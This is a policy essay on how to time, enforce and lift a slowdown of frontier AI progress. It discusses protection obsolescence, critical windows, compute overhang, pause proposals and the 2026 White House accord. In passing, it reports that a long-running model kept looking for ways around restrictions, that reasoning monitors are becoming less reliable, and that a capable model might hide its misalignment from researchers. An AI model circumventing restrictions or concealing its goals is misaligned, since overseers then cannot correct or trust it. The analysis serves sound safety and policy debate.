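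Protection built during a slowdown may become obsolete soon after the slowdown ends. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes this objection to OpenAI's approach in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He warns of sharp changes between models, after which old precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. OpenAI partly agrees, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In OpenAI's experience, earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections because this was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

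Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every six months, people build 10 units of protection in that time, and each new generation makes half of the existing protection useless. Protection settles at 20 units, because each generation destroys 10 and people add 10. If a slowdown then stretches two generations to a year each, people build 20 units in each, and protection rises to 30 units and then 35. After the slowdown ends, protection falls to 27.5, then about 24, then about 22, so most of the gain is gone within three generations.

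If protection never became obsolete, the slowdown would leave people 20 units ahead at every later AI generation. But if they learned a fixed amount from each generation, however long it remained in use, the slowdown would add no protection.

Real defences fall between these extremes:

| Protection | What it mainly requires | How well it works against more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired software | Maintainers' time, and tools that find flaws | Each repair lasts, but better models may find other flaws |
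| DNA screening | Time, money and rules | Still useful as long as an attacker has to order DNA |
| Incident reporting | Laws, and staff to study the reports | Still useful if people notice the incident |
| Tests based on past failures | Experience with models in use | Good for known failures, but may miss new ones |
| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Models that reason visibly | Already becoming less reliable |
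| Trained evaluators | Years of practice and access to models | Their skills remain useful, but they need new tests |

The defences that carry over best to new models do not depend on how a particular model works. A repaired flaw is closed to every attacker, and an incident report can be useful whatever caused the incident. Methods that depend on a model's habits, or on its inability to evade them, are more likely to fail when the model changes. This matters more for preventing loss of control than for preventing misuse, because many methods for keeping AI under control depend on how the AI behaves. Some alignment methods might improve as models do. OpenAI looks for such methods but acknowledges that nobody has proved that greater intelligence will help people align superintelligent systems.

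AI progress leaves no immunity behind by default. Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation to happen on its own, as when pedestrians became more careful around cars, but they do not expect it to be enough. People can still build protection deliberately, and some of it will last. A short slowdown helps most with defences that take time to build and do not depend on a particular model, such as secure software, DNA screening and incident reporting. It can also give alignment researchers a valuable start, but after it ended they would have to keep working and keep checking their methods against each new generation of models.

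## When to start a slowdown and when to lift it

A slowdown gives researchers and overseers more time before the next generation of models, but an extra month may be more useful at one stage of AI progress than at another. They can also lose some of that time if developers advance faster once the restriction ends. As with the 1918 flu closures, the result depends heavily on when the slowdown starts and what happens after it ends.

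### Gaining time near dangerous capabilities

The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, uses the term "critical window" for the range of AI capabilities in which preparation achieves the most, just before AI becomes seriously dangerous. In that window, researchers can experiment on models that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and AI can do more of the safety work. Political support may also be easier to find, for example when people have started to lose jobs to AI and voters can see what is coming.

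An early pause may add no time in the critical window. Suppose AI normally advances 20 levels a year and the window runs from level 60 to level 80. Suppose also that better chips and methods accumulate during a two-year pause, so that AI advances 30 levels a year for the two years after it.

| Policy | Years until AI reaches level 80 | Time in the critical window |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 | 12 months |
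| Two-year pause at level 20 | 5 | 8 months |
| Two-year pause at level 60 | 5.7 | 32 months |
| Half speed from level 60 to level 80 | 5 | 24 months |

The early pause and the half-speed policy both delay level 80 by a year, but the half-speed policy leaves three times as long in the window. The pause at level 60 does even better, but developers would have to stop at exactly the right moment, and researchers might run out of useful work on models of that level. For these reasons felipecalerof prefers to move slowly through the window, though the curves behind that argument are hypothetical, like the numbers here.

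Even the early pause gives people an extra year before level 80 to build defences that mainly need time. The case for waiting is strongest for alignment research.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different question. He asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people alive today the longest and best lives, on average. During each year of delay, people die whom superintelligent medicine might have saved, but researchers also gain time to make a catastrophe less likely.

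Bostrom's model divides the time before wide deployment into two phases. In the first, developers do not yet have AI with general human-level abilities, so researchers can study only its predecessors, and safety improves at a moderate rate. In the second, developers have such a system but have not yet deployed it widely. Safety then improves very rapidly for some weeks or months, quickly for about another year, moderately for several years, and finally very slowly. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to pause in the second phase for some months or a few years. In some cases, speeding up the first phase is even worthwhile, because it brings the rapid safety progress sooner.

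The advice to speed up assumes that safety research takes off once the dangerous system exists, which nobody has tested. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a very capable system might realise it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. Researchers would then have the real system to study but learn little from it. Waiting at that point is also far more dangerous than waiting earlier, as in Gan's scenario.

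### Recognising the moment

felipecalerof acknowledges that people may not know when they are in a critical window. The window has no clear start or end, and each danger may have its own window. A government deciding when to lock down can at least track hospital admissions, though even that signal comes late.

AI companies have announced their own triggers for a slowdown. In the summer of 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three of them of those promises in a letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. OpenAI had said in 2025 that if its AI reached a "critical" threshold, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders argued that it was time to keep these promises and demanded a pause.

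OpenAI had just placed its Astra model at that threshold. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Mowshowitz reports that it had no interest in an extended pause, and it began releasing Astra in September. OpenAI could say that it had kept its promise, which required a halt only until the safeguards were strong enough. But OpenAI judged whether they were, and a trigger does little to constrain a company that decides both when it has been reached and when the response is sufficient.

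Outside measurements could help time a slowdown. The signs felipecalerof suggests watching include how much AI raises researchers' productivity, what share of a company's computing power its AI uses for internal research, and how fast test scores climb. Governments could agree on thresholds in advance and have restrictions start automatically when AI crosses them, which would avoid a slow decision during fast progress.

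Tests can also determine how long a pause lasts. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 20 per cent of the time, so it usually passes. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even so, the best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures, which a pause of fixed length doesn't allow.

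Bostrom warns that if a pause starts too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have been useful. But starting too late is the more serious mistake. A government can ease an early slowdown and try again, as in the epidemic models, but it can't do so once people have irreversibly lost control of AI. Uncertainty about when to start is therefore a reason to begin with mild limits and have the means to tighten them.

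Many people in the industry want to prepare those means now. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

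Dean Ball, a technology policy writer who signed the letter, says in comments that Mowshowitz quotes that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Under such a slowdown, new work for overseers would probably arrive faster than it did in 2026, when maintainers of open-source software were already far behind. The slowdown could reduce overflow compared with an even faster advance, but it would keep demand under capacity only if capacity grew very quickly.

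### Faster progress after lifting

Overhang can build up because a limit rarely covers everything that contributes to AI progress. If governments restrict only the training of large models, manufacturers keep improving chips, companies keep building data centres and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the limit ends, developers can use all of this at once. Samuel Hammond, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, wrote in summer 2026 that recent advances had come mostly from older data centres, and that companies were about to open far larger ones.

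A complete rebound could cancel the benefit of a slowdown. In the hundred-unit example with fixed oversight capacity, holding progress to 5 units a year for two years reduced unchecked units from 75 to 67.5. If AI then advanced at 30 units a year and finished in year five, as it would have without the slowdown, 75 units would again go unchecked. If capacity instead doubles every two years, the same rebound leaves 37.2 units unchecked, slightly more than the 36.7 without a slowdown, because overseers have spare time during the slowdown and too little afterwards.

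There is no direct evidence of how large the rebound would be, because the deliberate delays AI companies have announced so far have lasted only weeks. As indirect evidence, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year limit, the same chips would do eight times as much work by the end.

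This is probably too high for a strict limit. Researchers discovered some methods only by training very large models, and they need large models to test new methods, so felipecalerof expects a limit on training to slow research on methods as well. A slowdown of several years might also reduce demand for chips, which would slow hardware progress because manufacturers improve chips partly by making and selling a lot of them. A six-month pause would hardly affect research or chipmaking and could leave nearly six months of unused progress, whereas a five-year slowdown might leave much less than five years' worth. But AI companies are also short of chips, and they might use every new one to serve customers instead of letting any sit idle. All of these effects are uncertain.

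One response is to restrict the things that accumulate. According to felipecalerof, the most direct target is the total computing power a company uses for research, because most of its improvements come from that research. That total is about ten times what a final training run uses, although this figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year. A cap could limit the total, a tax could discourage companies from approaching the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs would make evasion harder.

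Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if an international slowdown collapsed after several years, developers might resume the race with 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He would therefore take the more drastic step of having governments destroy the data centres built since the agreement began. Destroying them would remove much of the overhang, but each government would have to give up its new data centres just when it most feared falling behind.

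Governments can avoid a sudden jump in computing power by lifting the limit gradually, which doesn't require anyone to destroy anything. Suppose companies could train models with eight times as much computing power as the limit allows, and the amount they could use doubles every year. If governments remove the limit, the eightfold jump comes at once. If they let the limit double every six months instead, it takes three years to catch up with what companies could use. During that time, overseers can examine several generations of models, and governments can stop raising the limit if they find a serious problem.

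Delaying the release of an overhang also makes a slowdown harder to enforce, because as the overhang grows, forbidden systems become cheaper to build and developers gain more by breaking the rules. Eventually small groups or other countries might be able to build such systems. A limit that never rises could therefore become impossible to enforce, but lifting it suddenly allows the fastest rebound. Raising the limit steadily reduces both problems, though it gives researchers less time at each level than a complete halt would.

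### How the proposed slowdowns would end

The simplest rule is a fixed date. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more capable than GPT-4. Developers did not pause. A short, fixed pause is relatively easy to agree on, but it ends whether or not the work it was for is finished. felipecalerof thinks the main weakness of the proposed pause is that it would have added time in 2023 but none to a later critical window.

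A second kind of proposal would end the slowdown when AI is safe enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out such a plan for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model of that size, though people could keep using existing ones. To make hidden training difficult, the coalition would also ban groups of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities.

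This rule ties the end of the halt to its purpose, but somebody has to decide when the condition is met. Too strict a standard could turn a temporary halt into a permanent ban, which is one of Bostrom's worries, while impatient governments may decide too soon that it has been met.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify, Axios' *First look* reports. In the scenario, AI pauses at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. The economy would still roughly double in size every year. Its authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if it did happen, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15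 per cent.

Some people would avoid needing either a date or a safety condition by slowing AI now and keeping it slow until superintelligence arrives. For example, developers might take five to ten years to make as much progress as they made in 2025. Nobody would have to identify the critical window or decide when to resume. Critics reply that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right moment, and that governments can write and enforce a complete pause more easily than a slowdown. They add that a developer who moves slowly still has to know whether the next step is safe. Some of them would pause until scientists understood the current models, then take one step and pause again, much as Cotra suggested in 2023. This would make progress depend on understanding, whereas a steady slow pace could still be too fast for scientists to keep up.

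Limits within one country would be quicker to introduce. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered four options for the United States:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. They could, for instance, have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Companies spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose code and results they publish.
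3. Companies may use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
4. Independent assessors estimate the danger, and companies have to keep it below a maximum, such as a 1 per cent existential risk per month.

The first option is a stopgap until the government has something better. The others have no end date, though the government could adjust them as it learned more. The researchers hope an international agreement would eventually replace them. They consider the fourth option the best in principle because it limits risk directly and lets companies advance when they can show it is safe. However, their example limit of 1 per cent a month is alarmingly high, because it allows a risk of more than 11 per cent over a year.

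In November, Amodei proposed a much shorter wait. In the same essay, he rejects a pause and lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic will first wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The law he wants would set a limit of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

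In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement is still six generations of Anthropic's models away. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to between a year and a year and a half. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the company can keep using its older models for research during each wait.

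Two weeks is enough for some useful checks, as the British institute's quick tests of Mythos showed. But it is not enough to make much progress on alignment, and such a wait ends regardless of what evaluators find, unless somebody has the power to extend it. The embedded evaluators could matter more than the wait. With access similar to an employee's, they add oversight capacity and could supply independent evidence about whether to continue. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some.

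| Proposal | Main restriction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | No training of models beyond GPT-4 | At least six months passing |
| Scher and colleagues | No large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Evidence that superintelligence can be safe |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Slower, transparent research, with a pause at expert level | Solved alignment, with superintelligence expected in 2040 |
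| Lasting slowdown | A year's progress takes five to ten | The arrival of superintelligence |
| Lifland and colleagues | Limits on computing power, use of new models or risk | No fixed end; an international agreement may replace it |
| Amodei | A wait before new models help to build others | Each wait expires; the rule has no stated end |

### What the White House accord requires

The leading American companies have agreed to much less than any of these plans propose. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal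 team should confirm that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. It doesn't limit the speed of progress or set conditions under which a company would have to stop. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It mentions possible future laws, and Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

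If the companies keep to the accord, it could improve oversight without a slowdown. It could also increase demand for qualified outside auditors, and its value will depend on whether those auditors have enough time and access to do more than check paperwork.

### Rivals who do not slow down

A company or country that slows alone may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

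Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, however. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so a slowdown would leave them less to copy. A Chinese company might match today's best American models in six months and still take much longer to move beyond them. An American slowdown could therefore last somewhat longer than the present lead suggests, but nobody knows how much longer.

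Amodei also wants to preserve the US lead by keeping restrictions on chip exports to China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for waits of a few weeks or months, but it does not show that the United States could pause alone for several years.

Within one country, a slowdown might spread from one company to others. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the danger is now so great that each company should stop even if its rivals do not, because each one that stops makes it easier for the next. Hammond would rather have companies coordinate their delays under a narrow exemption from competition law. Either approach has to slow the companies behind the leaders too, or they will catch up and overseers will have more frontier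 developers to watch.

How China would react is uncertain. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He and his colleagues think both sides could verify a deal, because about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause might convince governments that AI is too important to share, and that an agreement might collapse amid cheating or accusations of cheating. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country advances.

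### The cost of delayed benefits

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

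which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. This compares launching now with never launching, so it says nothing about a short delay. His later models do allow for delay. With a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 after it, and no discounting of the future, another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than

(1 − x)/40 − 1/1,400

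At a 20 per cent risk, this comes to about 1.9 percentage points.

That threshold is probably too high for a short slowdown. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average life expectancy, but it is more than three times the actual rate, which Carlsmith used. Using the actual rate lowers the threshold to about half a percentage point, which is within the range he calculated.

The threshold also counts only people alive today. Bostrom stresses that the paper leaves out other important factors, including how to minimise existential risk for the sake of future generations. Counting those generations would justify longer delays if the delays made extinction less likely. Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His criticism applies better to the scenarios in which Bostrom would hurry towards human-level AI than to those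 in which he would pause before deploying it.

A slowdown confined to the frontier would not delay every benefit, because people could keep using existing models and finding new uses for them. Lifland and colleagues' second option might even give customers more computing power than they would otherwise get.

### Who holds the brake

Whoever enforces a slowdown gains power over an extremely valuable technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want Amodei or his industry to set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Outside auditors and public rules would partly answer this objection, but a voluntary wait that a company can shorten at will would not.

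Governments can also abuse the power to enforce a slowdown. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current race creates more. A government that builds the machinery for a slowdown early may also use it when another policy would have worked better.

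The choice of rule can limit the danger. It is easier to check whether a company spent 70 per cent of its computing power on customers than whether it kept existential risk below 1 per cent. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred limit on risk leaves more room for a malicious or incompetent government, because risk assessments are subjective. *Plan A* would have companies publish their research and let competitors catch up, so that no single company or government controlled the most capable AI. A limit could also expire unless the legislature voted to renew it. That would give the enforcers less power, but it would let opponents end the slowdown before the safety work was finished.
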